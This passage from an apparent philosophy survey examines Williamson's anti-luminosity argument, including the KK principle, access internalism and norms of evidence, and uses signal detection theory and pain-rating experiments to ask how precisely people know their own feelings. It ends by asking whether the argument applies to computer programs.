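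Suppose 355 is the fire-safety limit and you are the safety officer. The oracle has given you many levels of knowledge but no new reason to think that the room is within the limit, since it would have said the same thing if there had been 356 people or 400. Your knowledge that the room is safe is therefore no better than before. If the stakes were already high enough that you should count again, you still should.

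Salow considers the worry that the announcement destroys your original knowledge. On the probabilities he suggests, the announcement reduces the chance that there are between 345 and 355 people from about 92 per cent to about 61 per cent. He therefore changes the example so that the oracle says you did not overcount and did not miscount by between 1 and 7. The chance then rises to 94 per cent, and the same problem arises.

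He constructs similar examples for all three of Goldstein's principles and takes them to support KK. If omega knowledge is no better than ordinary knowledge, the arguments for its importance work only if anyone who knows something also has omega knowledge of it. But someone who rejects KK can instead conclude that the rules about driving and asserting do not iterate. Williamson's view would then have much less serious consequences than it seems to, because people would not need the further levels of knowledge it says they lack in order to act.

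### What this means for feelings

Restoring KK would not by itself make feelings luminous, because the principle applies only to what a person already knows. In the series of eleven cases, Margin implies that Anna feels cold in a₆ without knowing it, so KK does not apply. If she knows in a₅ that she feels cold, KK implies that she is in a position to know that she knows, but this does not give her knowledge in a₆ that she feels cold.

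Bonnay and Égré make the same point by treating the sizes in their example as temperatures, where 11 degrees is the highest temperature at which you feel cold. At 11 degrees, you feel cold but don't know that you do, even on the centred rule.

Some defences of KK are committed to luminous states. In Halpern's model, Magoo always knows his estimate, and on the information theory, people are always in a position to know which information-carrying state they are in. If feelings were states of this kind, they would be luminous too, but this would follow from what these theories assume about inner states rather than from KK.

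Someone who accepts KK but agrees with Williamson about feelings faces a further difficulty. Anna's knowledge that she feels cold, like the feeling itself, ends at some point during the morning. If her judgements about what she knows are as coarse as her judgements about how she feels, Williamson can repeat his argument for knowledge and conclude that, in the last case in which she knows that she feels cold, she does not know that she knows it. Bonnay and Égré reply that the two kinds of judgement need not have the same margin for error. But Anna presumably becomes less sure that she *knows* she feels cold as gradually as she becomes less sure that she feels cold, so they have to explain why only her loss of confidence about the feeling leaves her ignorant.

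## What follows for evidence, justification and rationality

In the last moment in which Anna feels cold, she doesn't know that she feels cold. This hardly matters to her, but Williamson concludes from cases like hers that people are *cognitively homeless*. Berker explains this as the claim that we have no guaranteed access to any substantial set of facts about our minds, our meanings or what we ought to think. Philosophers who believed in a cognitive home accepted that much of our thinking, in physics for example, takes place outside it. According to Williamson, they denied only that all of it could. Wittgenstein extended the home from the mind to everything of interest to philosophy.

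Cognitively homeless people lack only a guarantee of access, but several theories of justification depend on that guarantee.

### The argument against access internalism

Two people believe there is a fire in front of them. One sees a fire. The other is a brain in a vat, and a computer gives it exactly the same experiences. *Internalists* think the two beliefs are equally justified, because justification depends only on what is in a person's mind. *Externalists* think justification can also depend on other things, such as whether the person forms beliefs reliably.

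*Access internalism* is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be open to the believer on reflection. Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, distinguishes it from *mentalism*, which requires only that justifiers be mental states, whether or not the believer has access to them. Access internalists often object to reliability as a standard because people cannot always tell whether their beliefs meet it. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, turns this objection back on them. Her argument needs four premises:

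- *Access demand*: a standard of justification is acceptable only if people who reflect carefully can always tell whether their beliefs meet it.
- *External standards*: people cannot always tell whether their beliefs come from a reliable process.
- *Internal standards*: whether a belief meets an internal standard depends on some non-trivial condition, such as the belief's being probable on the person's evidence.
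- *Anti-luminosity*: no non-trivial condition is luminous.

The access demand rules out reliability as a standard of justification, given the premise that agents can't always know whether they meet an external standard. But if nothing non-trivial is luminous, the demand rules out every internal standard too. So only someone willing to reject every standard of justification can use the demand against reliability.

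The argument shows that one popular reason for internalism fails, but not that internalism is false. Mentalists can accept the conclusion, although Srinivasan asks why justification should depend only on mental states if we have no special access to them.

Keeping the access demand only for rationality would not help, because rationality can also fade gradually, as it did with the detective's suspicion of the butler. Showing that feelings are luminous because they partly consist in beliefs about them would not be enough either. The standards in question concern what a person's evidence supports, and it is much less plausible that evidence supports a claim partly because the person believes it does.

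### Not knowing one's own evidence

Suppose Anna treats the fact that she feels cold as evidence that the heating has failed. In a₆, the last case in which she feels cold, she has this evidence but cannot know that she has it. If she follows the rule of believing only what is probable on her evidence, she may be unable to tell whether the rule allows her to believe that the heating has failed.

This matters for an old argument about what evidence is. Seeing that there is a fire is a *factive* state, since it requires a fire, whereas seeming to see one is not. Smithies reconstructs the argument that our evidence comes only from states of the non-factive kind:

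1. People can always know what their evidence is.
2. They can know this only if they can always know which of the states that determine their evidence they are in.
3. They cannot always know whether they are in a factive state, because an illusion may deceive them.
4. So factive states do not determine their evidence.

Williamson rejects the first step. On his view, a person's evidence is everything they know, so the person who sees the fire has more evidence than the brain in the vat. The brain cannot tell how little evidence it has. This view also lets him answer sceptics who argue that we do not know about the outside world because a brain in a vat would have the same evidence as we do.

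Anti-luminosity defends the view that evidence is knowledge, but doesn't establish it. Anna's case shows that people can be ignorant of their evidence, but her evidence in a₆ could still consist of how things seem to her. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) objects that philosophers who start from appearances usually credit us with an immediate awareness of them, which he says is really knowledge "turned inward and implausibly idealised". Treating evidence as knowledge also has odd results. In cases of improbable knowing, it is probable on a person's evidence that she lacks some of the evidence she has.

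### Norms that nobody can always follow

The same shift from the world to the mind is common in ethics. Some consequentialists say that people should do whatever would have the best results. Critics object that nobody can always know which action that is, and propose that people should instead do what they believe would have the best results, or what probably would. But on Srinivasan's view, people cannot always know what they believe or what is probable on their evidence either.

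She calls a norm *lucid* if a competent person who knows the norm can always tell which of their available actions would conform to it. There are no lucid norms without luminous conditions. Whether this is a problem depends on what we want from norms, and internalists have usually wanted them to guide us and to be closely connected to blame.

Guidance requires less than lucidity. Srinivasan gives the example of a rule that at Passover one should lay a place for each guest plus one more. A host cannot always know how many people will come, yet the rule plainly guides hosts. She also imagines a rule that people with lottery tickets should buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow. Nobody can know today whether buying a Ferrari would follow the rule, but people can know that their ticket will probably lose and can keep their money. If such rules guide us well enough,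 guidance is no reason to prefer norms about the mind. Requiring lucidity for guidance would not supply a reason either, because norms about the mind would then also fail to guide us reliably.

The connection between breaking a norm and being to blame is harder to defend. Internalists often assume that a competent person who knows a norm and breaks it must be to blame. Suppose Fred wants to give money to the more effective of two charities and researches them thoroughly. The evidence he finds is misleading, so he gives to the wrong one, and we do not blame him. An internalist will say that the norm was badly chosen, and that Fred should give to whichever charity his *evidence* favours. But suppose his evidence favours one charity by a tiny amount, and after careful thought he judges that it favours the other. He then breaks the new norm, again through no fault of his own. Srinivasan concludes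 that people can break any norm blamelessly, even if everyone is competent, well informed about the norms and eager to obey them. She compares this to the Greek view of Oedipus, who broke a sacred law because he did not know who his parents were.

### Whether some norm can always guide

Bradley grants that no non-trivial norm can guide us in every situation but denies that this leaves us without guidance, because in each situation there may still be *some* norm that can guide us. Similarly, he notes, every mountain may have been climbed by someone, although nobody has climbed them all.

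In a₆ Anna cannot use the toy norm that if you feel cold, you should dance, because she cannot know that she feels cold. But she can know that she does not feel hot, so she can use a weaker norm, such as that if you do not feel hot, you may dance. This does not give her all the guidance she needs, because it only permits her to dance, and if the original norm is correct, she *should* dance in a₆.

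Bradley's more ambitious proposal removes this mismatch. His "Uber-norm" is a long list of conditionals, each specifying what a person should do if a certain body of evidence about her own mind is all the evidence of that kind she *knows*. Since she always has some body of such knowledge, even if it is empty, one of the conditionals always applies to her. So what she should do in a₆ depends on what she knows about how she feels, not on whether she feels cold.

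But the agent may not know which conditional applies, because she may not know exactly what she knows. Bradley replies that a norm can still guide her, as long as she responds to what she knows. Similarly, speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and Huckleberry Finn helps a runaway slave even though he thinks it is wrong.

This reply weakens the case for access. If responding to a fact is enough for guidance, a person with good eyesight could follow a norm about reliability without knowing that her eyesight is reliable. Bradley suggests that inner states are special because they are well integrated with the rest of the mind, including the systems that control movement. But integration is not the same as access, and he agrees that these considerations support mentalism better than access internalism. McAllister (2023) reaches a similar position by a different argument in *Rescuing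 a traditional argument for internalism*. He defends the hope, which he finds in Locke and Descartes, that anyone who takes enough care can be sure of having justified beliefs. He does this without relying on luminosity by counting a state as internal if the systems that form our rational beliefs have direct access to it, and he acknowledges that this departs from access internalism.

### Justified or merely excused

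Externalists still have to explain why the brain in the vat seems to be doing nothing wrong. Williamson says it has an excuse. *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic* (Cohen and Comesaña 2013) discusses his example of a competent and careful surgeon who kills a patient because a resentful lab technician has switched the labels on two bottles. The surgeon has a perfect excuse, but he was not justified in killing the patient. Similarly, Williamson holds that a belief is *fully justified* only if it is knowledge. The brain in the vat has an excuse for its false beliefs because it mistakes them for knowledge.

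On this view, Anna also needs an excuse. In a₆ she may attend as closely as she can and correctly believe that she feels cold, yet still not be fully justified, because her belief is not knowledge.

Cohen and Comesaña reply with a second surgeon, who grabs the nearest bottle and carelessly assumes it is the right one. He also thinks he is doing the right thing, but nobody would excuse him. The careful surgeon's mistake, by contrast, was rational because he had good evidence about the bottle. So this kind of excuse depends on the careful surgeon's prior justification for believing he was doing the right thing. They call this *rational justification*, and they think the brain in the vat has it too, because rationality requires people to follow their evidence even when it misleads them.

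Rational justification is different from an excuse. If the second surgeon had been careless because of a minor stroke, we would excuse him, but he would still have had no good reason to trust the bottle. Cohen and Comesaña also deny that knowledge is a higher grade of justification. Suppose two people each shoot at a terrorist who is about to blow up a school, and only one hits him. The one who hit him did better, but both were equally justified in shooting.

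Williamson can separate the two surgeons without calling either justified. He distinguishes a primary norm for belief, which on his view is to believe only what one knows, from a secondary norm of being disposed to comply with it. A tertiary norm is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in one's situation. Only the careful surgeon does what a conscientious person would have done. Williamson thinks that meeting only the tertiary norm excuses a belief without justifying it, because some beliefs appear to meet the norm but seem unjustified. In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra argues that these beliefs do not meet the norm once we state it more carefully. Williamson therefore needs another reason to deny that the brain in the vat is justified.

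The example of the surgeons is a good argument for rational justification, but it does not show that people always have access to whether their beliefs are rational. The careful surgeon's belief is rational because of the evidence he has, whether or not he could always tell what his evidence supports. Cohen and Comesaña can therefore both keep the internalist verdict about the brain in the vat and agree with Williamson that people sometimes cannot know whether their beliefs are rational.

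### Having a justification that one cannot use

Smithies tries to save access itself. He first considers Berker's suggestion that feeling cold may be *lustrous* even if it is not luminous. A condition is lustrous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to believe *with justification* that it obtains. A justified belief can be false, so a nearby mistake does not obviously prevent Anna from having one.

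Smithies doubts that this is enough. Perhaps anyone who sees a fire can justifiably believe that they see one, so seeing may be lustrous too. To show that appearances are special, an internalist should say that we can always form a justified belief about *whether* things appear a certain way. But he argues that Williamson's reasoning applies to this claim. Suppose you see a precise shade, red-48, but cannot reliably tell it from red-47 or red-49 when you see them one after another. If you judge that your experience is of red-48, you would probably have judged the same if it had been of red-47. Your judgement is true but not justified, because it does not respond to the experience that is supposed to justify it.

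Smithies's solution is to distinguish having a justification from being able to use it. Your experience gives you justification to believe that you are experiencing red-48, but you can't discriminate shades finely enough to properly base a belief on that justification. He says that you are in an *epistemic* position to have a justified belief, but not in a *doxastic* one. He draws the same distinction for knowledge.

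Williamson's argument depends on a series of cases in which each is close to the next. Smithies points out that cases can be close in what the agent believes or in what evidence she has. Anna's beliefs are almost the same in a₆ and a₇, so the argument may show that she cannot use her justification in a₆. But her evidence in a₆ supports the claim that she feels cold, while her evidence in a₇ supports the claim that she does not. If we measure closeness by evidence, no series of small steps leads from feeling cold to not feeling cold.

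An externalist could make the same move and say that even the brain in a vat has justification to believe that it is in a vat, but cannot use it. Smithies answers that no false belief could then be justified. Anyone who did not know something would have justification to believe that they did not know it, and this would defeat their justification for the original belief. Only people in a position to know something would therefore have justification to believe it. This consequence is unattractive, but it will not worry Williamson much, since he already thinks that only knowledge is fully justified.

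Smithies preserves an ideal that internalists care about, since on his view an ideal thinker in a vat would believe exactly what her experience supports without having to know anything about the vat. But he cannot preserve the role of justification in guiding belief, or its connection to blame. In a₆, Anna has a justification that she could not use however closely she attended, so she is not at fault if she fails to believe in accordance with it. An internalist who rejected reliability as a standard because people cannot always tell whether they meet it has the same reason to reject Smithies's standard.

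### A smaller home

Others accept Williamson's conclusion but deny that it has serious consequences. Reed (2006) argues in *Shelter for the cognitively homeless* that Williamson attacks too strong a notion of luminosity, and that a weaker one escapes his argument and is still substantial enough for the Cartesian tradition. Smithies groups Reed with Earl Conee, who defended a cognitive home in *The Comforts of Home* (2005). According to Smithies, such replies all claim that one can always know that a condition obtains when it obtains in some restricted way, such as safely, determinately, intensely or to a sufficient degree.

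The scale of coldness illustrates how a restriction might work. Suppose that Anna feels cold at 0 units or above and *intensely* cold at 5 units or above, and that she can know that her feeling is above a certain level only if it is at least 5 units above that level. Then whenever she feels intensely cold, she is in a position to know that she feels cold, as the restricted claim requires.

Even if the access internalist says that only intense feelings justify beliefs, Anna can still fail to know whether her belief is justified. She has to be at 10 units or above to know that she feels intensely cold. Between 5 and 10 units, she knows that she feels cold but not that she feels intensely cold.

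Williamson is too harsh when he dismisses proposals of this sort as "a pointless compromise". Someone in a vat can be wrong about the whole outside world, even about a bath that seems very hot or a fire that seems very large. If anyone who felt intensely cold could know that they felt cold, our access to feelings would still differ from our access to baths and fires. *Luminous enough for a cognitive home* (Fumerton 2009) defends this kind of difference, claiming that our inner lives are a special sort of home, unlike the rest of what we think we know. That fits the Cartesian picture well, but it does not meet the access demand, which allows no exceptions.

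Fumerton is interested in the inner life as a foundation for other knowledge. *Foundationalists* hold that all knowledge rests on beliefs that need no support from others, and some have taken these beliefs to concern luminous states. Weatherson argues that this version of foundationalism fails even if Williamson's argument fails too. He thinks it is an open question whether people, like Mr Davis, have any luminous states. If all knowledge had to rest on such states, it would also be an open question whether anyone knows anything. But we obviously know many things, so the mere possibility that nothing is luminous is enough to discredit this account of knowledge.

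A foundationalist could reverse the argument and conclude that, since we do know things, we must have luminous states. But it would be surprising if this settled a question about how brains produce feelings. Foundationalists can more easily give up luminosity and keep the foundations, because a belief can support others without belonging to a class of states that are always knowable. At dawn, when Anna is freezing, she knows without inference that she feels cold, and she can base other beliefs on that knowledge whatever happens in a₆.

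### How much boundary cases prove

Williamson's argument guarantees failures only near boundaries. Whether these can support his larger conclusions depends on the strength of the claim they are meant to refute. The access demand requires that people can *always* tell whether they meet a standard, so even one exception lasting a millisecond refutes it. Internalists who treated the demand as a matter of principle therefore cannot dismiss an exception because it is small.

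Srinivasan, however, considers a weaker internalist claim, that internalist norms guide us *more often* than external ones and can be broken blamelessly *less often*. Boundary cases alone do not threaten this claim. The brain in the vat can never tell that its beliefs about its surroundings are unreliable, whereas Anna loses track of how she feels only for a short part of the morning.

The size of the problem also depends on how precise the norm is. Suppose Anna can judge how probable something is on her evidence only to within 0.02. If a norm requires her to believe whatever has a probability of at least 0.9, she can know that a claim qualifies when its probability is 0.95, and she is in doubt only close to 0.9. But if a norm requires her confidence to *equal* the probability, every case is a boundary case, and she can never know that she has complied, because she cannot distinguish 0.73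 from 0.74. Srinivasan reports that she often cannot tell, however hard she introspects, exactly how confident she is or how probable something is on her evidence. Williamson's argument is therefore a bigger problem for theories of rationality stated in terms of exact probabilities than for those that use coarser categories.

An externalist would need failures of self-knowledge far from any boundary to show that internal norms are in general no better than external ones. Srinivasan cites Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues from psychological evidence that people are often wrong about their own imagery, emotions and experiences, and know them less well than the world around them. If he is right, a norm about the outside world could be easier to follow than one about the mind. Whether it is depends on how accurately people know their own states, which Williamson's argument does not settle.

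## Measuring how precisely people know their own states

Williamson's argument implies that Anna stops knowing that she feels cold before she stops feeling cold, but not how long before. Her ignorance might last a millisecond or half the morning, depending on how exact her judgements about her feelings are. Psychologists have developed ways to measure how exact a judgement is, mainly for sight and memory, but some have applied them to warmth and pain.

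### A noisy reading of a feeling

Suppose that Anna's feeling of cold has a strength x, and that when she attends to it she gets a reading of x with some random noise added. She says that she feels cold if the reading is above a criterion c. If the noise has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then

P(yes) = Φ((x − c)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

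Anna feels cold at 0 units or above on the scale of coldness used earlier. Suppose that her criterion is also 0. When she feels cold at a level of x units, she wrongly says no with probability 1 − Φ(x/σ). Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, this probability is at most 5 per cent only if her feeling is at least 1.645σ above the criterion, which is 3.29 units if σ is 2.

| Strength of feeling, in units | She says yes | She wrongly says no |
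|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3.29 | 95% | 5% |
| 4.65 | 99% | 1% |

If Anna warms by one unit every 3.6 minutes, as before, her error rate is above 5 per cent for the last 12 minutes that she feels cold, and above 1 per cent for the last 17. The error rate is never exactly zero, however far she is from the criterion.

A badly placed criterion shifts the range in which Anna's answers are unpredictable, while more noise widens it. If her criterion were 1 instead of 0, she would need a strength of 4.29 units to say yes 95 per cent of the time, but she would say no at least 95 per cent of the time at −2.29 units or below. The range between these strengths would be as wide as before, but it would no longer be centred on the point where she stops feeling cold.

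Anna could reduce the noise by averaging several readings. With 100 independent readings, σ would fall from 2 to 0.2, and the distance she needs would fall from 3.29 units to 0.33. But if each reading took a second, her feeling would weaken by 0.46 units while she collected them.

The model treats the reading and the feeling as separate. Defenders of a constitutive connection will say that, for a careful subject, there is no noise between the two. An experiment would therefore have to determine the value of σ.

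### Sensitivity, confidence and calibration

*Signal detection theory*, the standard framework for such experiments, uses d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well a person can tell two states apart. This is the distance between the states divided by σ. If Anna's feeling is sometimes at 2 units and sometimes at −2, and σ is 2, then d′ is 4/2, or 2.

Experimenters cannot observe σ, but they can work out d′ from a person's answers:

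d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is how often Anna says yes in the stronger state, the false-alarm rate is how often she says yes in the weaker one, and z is the inverse of Φ. With her criterion at 0, she says yes 84 per cent of the time in the stronger state and 16 per cent in the weaker. z converts these rates to 1 and −1, so d′ is 2. If she becomes more cautious and raises her criterion to 2, the rates drop to 50 and 2.3 per cent, which convert to 0 and −2. Her d′ is still 2, because she can still tell the states apart equally well.

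One can then ask how well a person knows when her own judgements are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this *metacognitive sensitivity*, and distinguish it from how confident she is overall. Suppose that someone rates her confidence from 1 to 4 after each judgement, with these results:

| Confidence | Share of her correct judgements | Share of her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
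| 4 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% |

If only a rating of 4 counts as confident, she is confident in 40 per cent of her correct judgements and 10 per cent of her mistakes. If 3 also counts, the figures are 70 and 30 per cent, and if 2 does too, they are 90 and 60 per cent. Plotting each pair as a point and joining the points gives the *second-order ROC curve*. The area under it is 0.75 in this example. It would be 0.5 if her confidence was unrelated to whether she was right, and 1 if she was always more confident when right than when wrong.

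The area under the type 2 ROC curve depends on how hard the task is. A person who can only guess cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones, however good she is at assessing her own judgements. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed *meta-d′* to deal with this problem. It is the d′ that an ideal judge of her own performance would need to produce the confidence ratings the person gave. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, and Fleming and Lau would say that 30 per cent of the evidence behind her judgements was lost when she rated her confidence.

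*Calibration* is different from the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A person is well calibrated if, for example, she is right 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and who is 90 per cent sure of every correct answer and 80 per cent sure of every wrong one. She is overconfident, but her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly. Someone else who got 60 per cent right and was 60 per cent sure every time would be perfectly calibrated, but her confidence would not show which answers were right.

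The area under the curve depends only on the order of a person's ratings. Someone who was 80.1 per cent sure of each correct answer and 80 per cent sure of each wrong one would have an area of 1. Confidence-safety depends on how far confidence falls between a case in which someone is right and a similar case in which she would be wrong. An area of 1 therefore cannot show that a person meets the standard of confidence-safety.

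Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using six large datasets. To check the measures' validity, he lowered the confidence ratings for some correct judgements and raised them for some mistakes, and every measure fell. But meta-d′ rose steeply as tasks became easier, with an average effect size of 2.47 (0.8 usually counts as large). Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of this dependence but overcorrected slightly, giving an effect size of −0.18.

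Scores also varied from day to day. When 70 people repeated a task on six days, the ratio had a reliability of only 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.16 with 50. A reliability of 1 would mean that people's scores agreed perfectly across days. A single session is therefore a poor measure of how good someone generally is at knowing when she is right.

### Judging warmth and pain

Beck, Peña-Vivas and colleagues (2019), in *Metacognition across sensory modalities*, applied these measures to bodily sensations. A heated probe touched the back of each participant's hand twice, and the participant said which touch was warmer or, on another day, which was more painful. In a third task, participants compared the contrast of two striped patterns. The 36 participants completed 160 scored trials of each task and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after every judgement. A computer adjusted the difference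 between the two stimuli to keep them right about 71 per cent of the time.

| Task | d′ | meta-d′ | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrast | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Warmth | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pain | 1.23 | 1.05 | 0.88 |

(Each ratio is an average of individual participants' ratios, so it can differ from the ratio of the two averages beside it.)

Beck and colleagues expected people to be worse at assessing their judgements of warmth and pain than their judgements of visual contrast. They found no difference in the ratio, although the result only just met their threshold for moderate evidence of no difference. People who were good at assessing their judgements of contrast also tended to be good at assessing their judgements of warmth, but not of pain.

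A ratio near 1 means that people's confidence reflected nearly all the evidence behind their judgements. It doesn't mean that they know their sensations almost perfectly, because that evidence can be poor. In the warmth task, one touch was always at 38 degrees and the other could be as warm as 43, yet some participants sometimes chose the wrong one even at the largest difference. A person can therefore have a wide margin for error and still be well aware of how unreliable her judgements are within it.

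### Rating the same stimulus again

In the laboratory experiments most like Anna's morning, people rate how a stimulus feels and later rate the same stimulus again without knowing it is the same. *Relations between short-term memory and the within-subject variability of experimental pain* (Canaipa, Khallouf and colleagues, 2022) used this method with 121 healthy people and 29 women with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain. The researchers applied seven temperatures from 44 to 50 degrees to each person's arm, seven times each in random order, and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 100 each time.

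The healthy group's average rating rose from 8.7 at the lowest temperature to 60.4 at the highest, so people were clearly responding to the heat. But their ratings of the same temperature varied. On a measure of consistency that equals 1 when repeated ratings agree perfectly, the healthy group averaged 0.67 and the patients 0.55. *Limitations in the Assessment of Pain Reporting Reliability* reports a later experiment with the same procedure, in which the variability was 22.2 points on the rating scale for temperatures within a person's pain range and 14.0 points for temperatures below their pain threshold. The smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean that people know mild sensations better, since ratings near the bottom of a scale can't go much lower.

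The same temperature does not always produce the same feeling, so this scatter cannot simply be treated as σ and used to calculate a margin. In *An Improved Model of Heat-Induced Hyperalgesia*, 18 volunteers received sixty identical 48-degree stimuli, and their average rating rose from 57.4 in the first six to 72.2 in the last six. The heat also produced a spreading redness on their skin, so later stimuli probably did hurt more. In *Dysregulated Pain–Autonomic Responses in Patients With Nonspecific Chronic Low Back Pain*, by contrast, heat-pain ratings fell by about 17 per cent on average from the first block of stimuli to the second.

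If changes in the feeling and errors in reporting it are independent, their variances add up:

variance of ratings = variance of feelings + variance of reporting errors.

Suppose that the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 in each of three cases. In the first, the feeling never varies, so all the scatter is reporting error, and the distance needed for a 5 per cent error rate is 3.29 units, as before. In the second, the feeling has a standard deviation of 1.6, so the reporting error has a standard deviation of 1.2 (because 1.6² + 1.2² = 2²), and the distance is 1.97 units. In the third, the feeling accounts for all the scatter, and the distance is zero.

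Canaipa and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing participants' memory for strings of digits. Patients with better memories gave more consistent ratings (a correlation of 0.39), and the healthy group showed a weaker trend (0.17). The researchers suggest that people compare each pain with the ones just before it, so a poor memory adds error to the report without changing the pain. That is plausible, but the patients' result only just reached statistical significance, and something like fatigue could affect both memory and how steadily a person feels pain.

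The same ambiguity arises in Chan and Tsoi's (2026) *Effects of Contact‐Heat Stimulation Intensity on the Reliability of Subjective Pain Rating*. They gave 30 people pairs of heat stimuli and asked them to rate the second. Among people with high heat tolerance, ratings were less consistent when the first stimulus was hotter than the second. Chan and Tsoi suggest that the effects of a hotter stimulus may take longer to wear off, and that these people may exert more mental control over their response. Lingering effects would change the feeling itself, whereas mental control might change the feeling, the report or both.

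### The missing yardstick

An experimenter can use a thermometer to check someone's judgment of temperature, but has no comparable instrument for checking a judgment about a feeling. In Beck and colleagues' pain task, a participant was "correct" if she said that the hotter touch hurt more. But the hotter touch could land on a less sensitive patch of skin and actually hurt less. If she said so, the computer would mark her wrong even though she was right about her pain.

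In *Confidence in subjective pain is predicted by reaction time during decision making*, Dildine, Necka and Atlas (2020) object that tasks with correct answers measure how people process harmful stimuli, not pain. Their own task had no correct answers. Eighty volunteers rated their pain after each of 24 heat stimuli, then rated their uncertainty about that rating from 0 to 100. The average uncertainty was only 9.5, and people reported none in 42.5 per cent of trials. They tended to take longer to rate their pain when they were less certain. In the trials they rated as painful, they were also slightly less certain at lower temperatures (average correlation −0.09), as one would expect if confidence declines towards the point where pain begins.

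These results show that people are sometimes unsure how to rate their pain, but not whether that uncertainty was justified or even what it was about. A participant may know exactly how much her arm hurts and be unsure whether to call it a six or a seven.

Confidence in a perceptual judgement can also fail to reflect knowledge of an experience. Fleming and Lau describe someone who vividly hallucinates a target and confidently reports seeing one. The experimenter counts this as a confident mistake, which lowers the person's metacognitive sensitivity, but she may be quite right about what she is experiencing. Conversely, in a form of blindsight, brain-damaged patients have a "hunch" that something is there but deny having any visual experience of it. Their confidence can still be a better than chance guide to whether they are right about the object.

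Brain scans do not provide an independent measure of pain against which to check what people say they feel. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* reports that differences between people's pain ratings do not correspond to differences in their brain activation. Even if they did, researchers would have needed people's reports to learn which activity goes with which degree of pain.

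### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

Schwitzgebel, whose doubts about self-knowledge Srinivasan cites, thinks that people make serious mistakes about their current experience even when they attend to it calmly. For example, many people believe that they see a wide area clearly at any given moment. But if you stare at a point straight ahead and slowly move a playing card in from the side, you will probably be unable to tell its suit until it is almost in front of you. People who try this often conclude that they had been wrong about their visual experience all their lives. Similarly, if you picture the front of your house, it is surprisingly hard to say how much of the mental image is distinct at once.

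Errors like these would limit self-knowledge much more than Williamson's argument does, because they are not confined to boundaries. But the lack of an independent measure is a problem for Schwitzgebel too. The card shows how little people can *identify* at the edge of their vision, but not that their experience there is unclear. If people conclude that it is unclear by looking again and noticing, they are relying on introspection to correct introspection. The example then suggests only that careless introspection is unreliable, which a defender of luminosity can accept, since luminosity allows for carelessness.

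Schwitzgebel can answer that careful introspection fails as well. In the early twentieth century, psychologists in Würzburg trained people to observe their own thinking and reported thoughts without any imagery. Edward Titchener, who trained his observers at Cornell just as hard, reported that there were none. This is Schwitzgebel's better evidence, because more care seemed unlikely to settle the dispute. Still, the two groups may have had different experiences, or used "imagery" differently. They were also asking a general question about what thinking consists of. Anna, freezing at dawn, asks only whether she feels cold, and the psychologists' disagreement gives her little reason to doubt her answer.

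### From error rates to limits on knowledge

Suppose an experiment could somehow isolate the noise in Anna's judgements, and σ turned out to be 2. At 3.29 units she would wrongly say no one time in twenty, and she would not then know that she feels cold, because she would not believe it. The error rate does not settle whether she knows it the other nineteen times, when she correctly says yes. To settle that, we need a condition such as safety, which she meets only if she could not easily have said yes when she did not feel cold.

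The answer depends on which cases count as similar. Anna wrongly says yes almost half the time when her feeling is just below 0 units. If cases up to 4 units away count as similar, these mistakes make her belief at 3.29 units unsafe. If only cases up to 1 unit away count, her belief is safe. The distance of 3.29 units came from a 5 per cent limit on errors, and nothing about knowledge requires that particular limit. One could argue that more cases count as similar for a person with noisier judgements, so that her margin widens as σ grows, but this is a claim about knowledge that measuring σ could not establish.

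Anna could avoid most false beliefs by raising her criterion to 3.29 units. When she did not feel cold, she would then say yes at most 5 per cent of the time, however close she was to the boundary. But she would say yes only half the time at a strength of 3.29 units, and would need 6.58 units to say it 95 per cent of the time. She passes that level about 24 minutes before she stops feeling cold. As long as σ is greater than zero, no criterion lets her say yes whenever she feels cold and never when she does not.

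## Whether exact access to one's own data removes the limit

Anna's judgements about her feelings are noisy, but a computer program can read a number from its own memory and get the same digits every time, so its σ is practically zero. Whether Williamson's argument applies to such a program depends on what the argument requires of an agent.

### What the argument needs

The argument has three ingredients:

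- *Gradual change*: the condition can cease to obtain through a series of very small steps.
- *Similar responses*: in very similar cases, the agent could easily have the same belief or almost the same confidence.
- *Safety*: knowledge must be safe from error in those cases.

The safety principle is a claim about knowledge, so if true, it presumably holds for every agent. But conditions differ in whether they change gradually, and agents differ in whether they respond similarly to similar cases.

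Philosophers disagree about which agents the argument is meant to cover. According to Srinivasan, some of Williamson's critics, including Berker, seem to think they can answer him by describing a possible creature whose feelings are luminous. She replies that they misunderstand the debate. Her version of the argument rests on an empirical claim about creatures like us, and she grants that feeling cold and many other conditions could be luminous for other possible creatures. She thinks we should care whether *we* are luminous because our epistemology and ethics may assume that we are.

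The definition of luminosity explains part of the disagreement. A single human exception shows that feeling cold is not luminous, but feeling cold might still be luminous *for* another kind of subject, if we consider only cases with subjects of that kind. Srinivasan's concession allows for this, and computers are an obvious candidate.

She adds that how similar two situations are depends partly on the agent. If an agent has no disposition at all to believe the same thing in both, that is part of what makes them dissimilar. So to tell whether the argument applies to a program, we have to know how the program responds to its states as well as how close together they are.

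### A limit on reports

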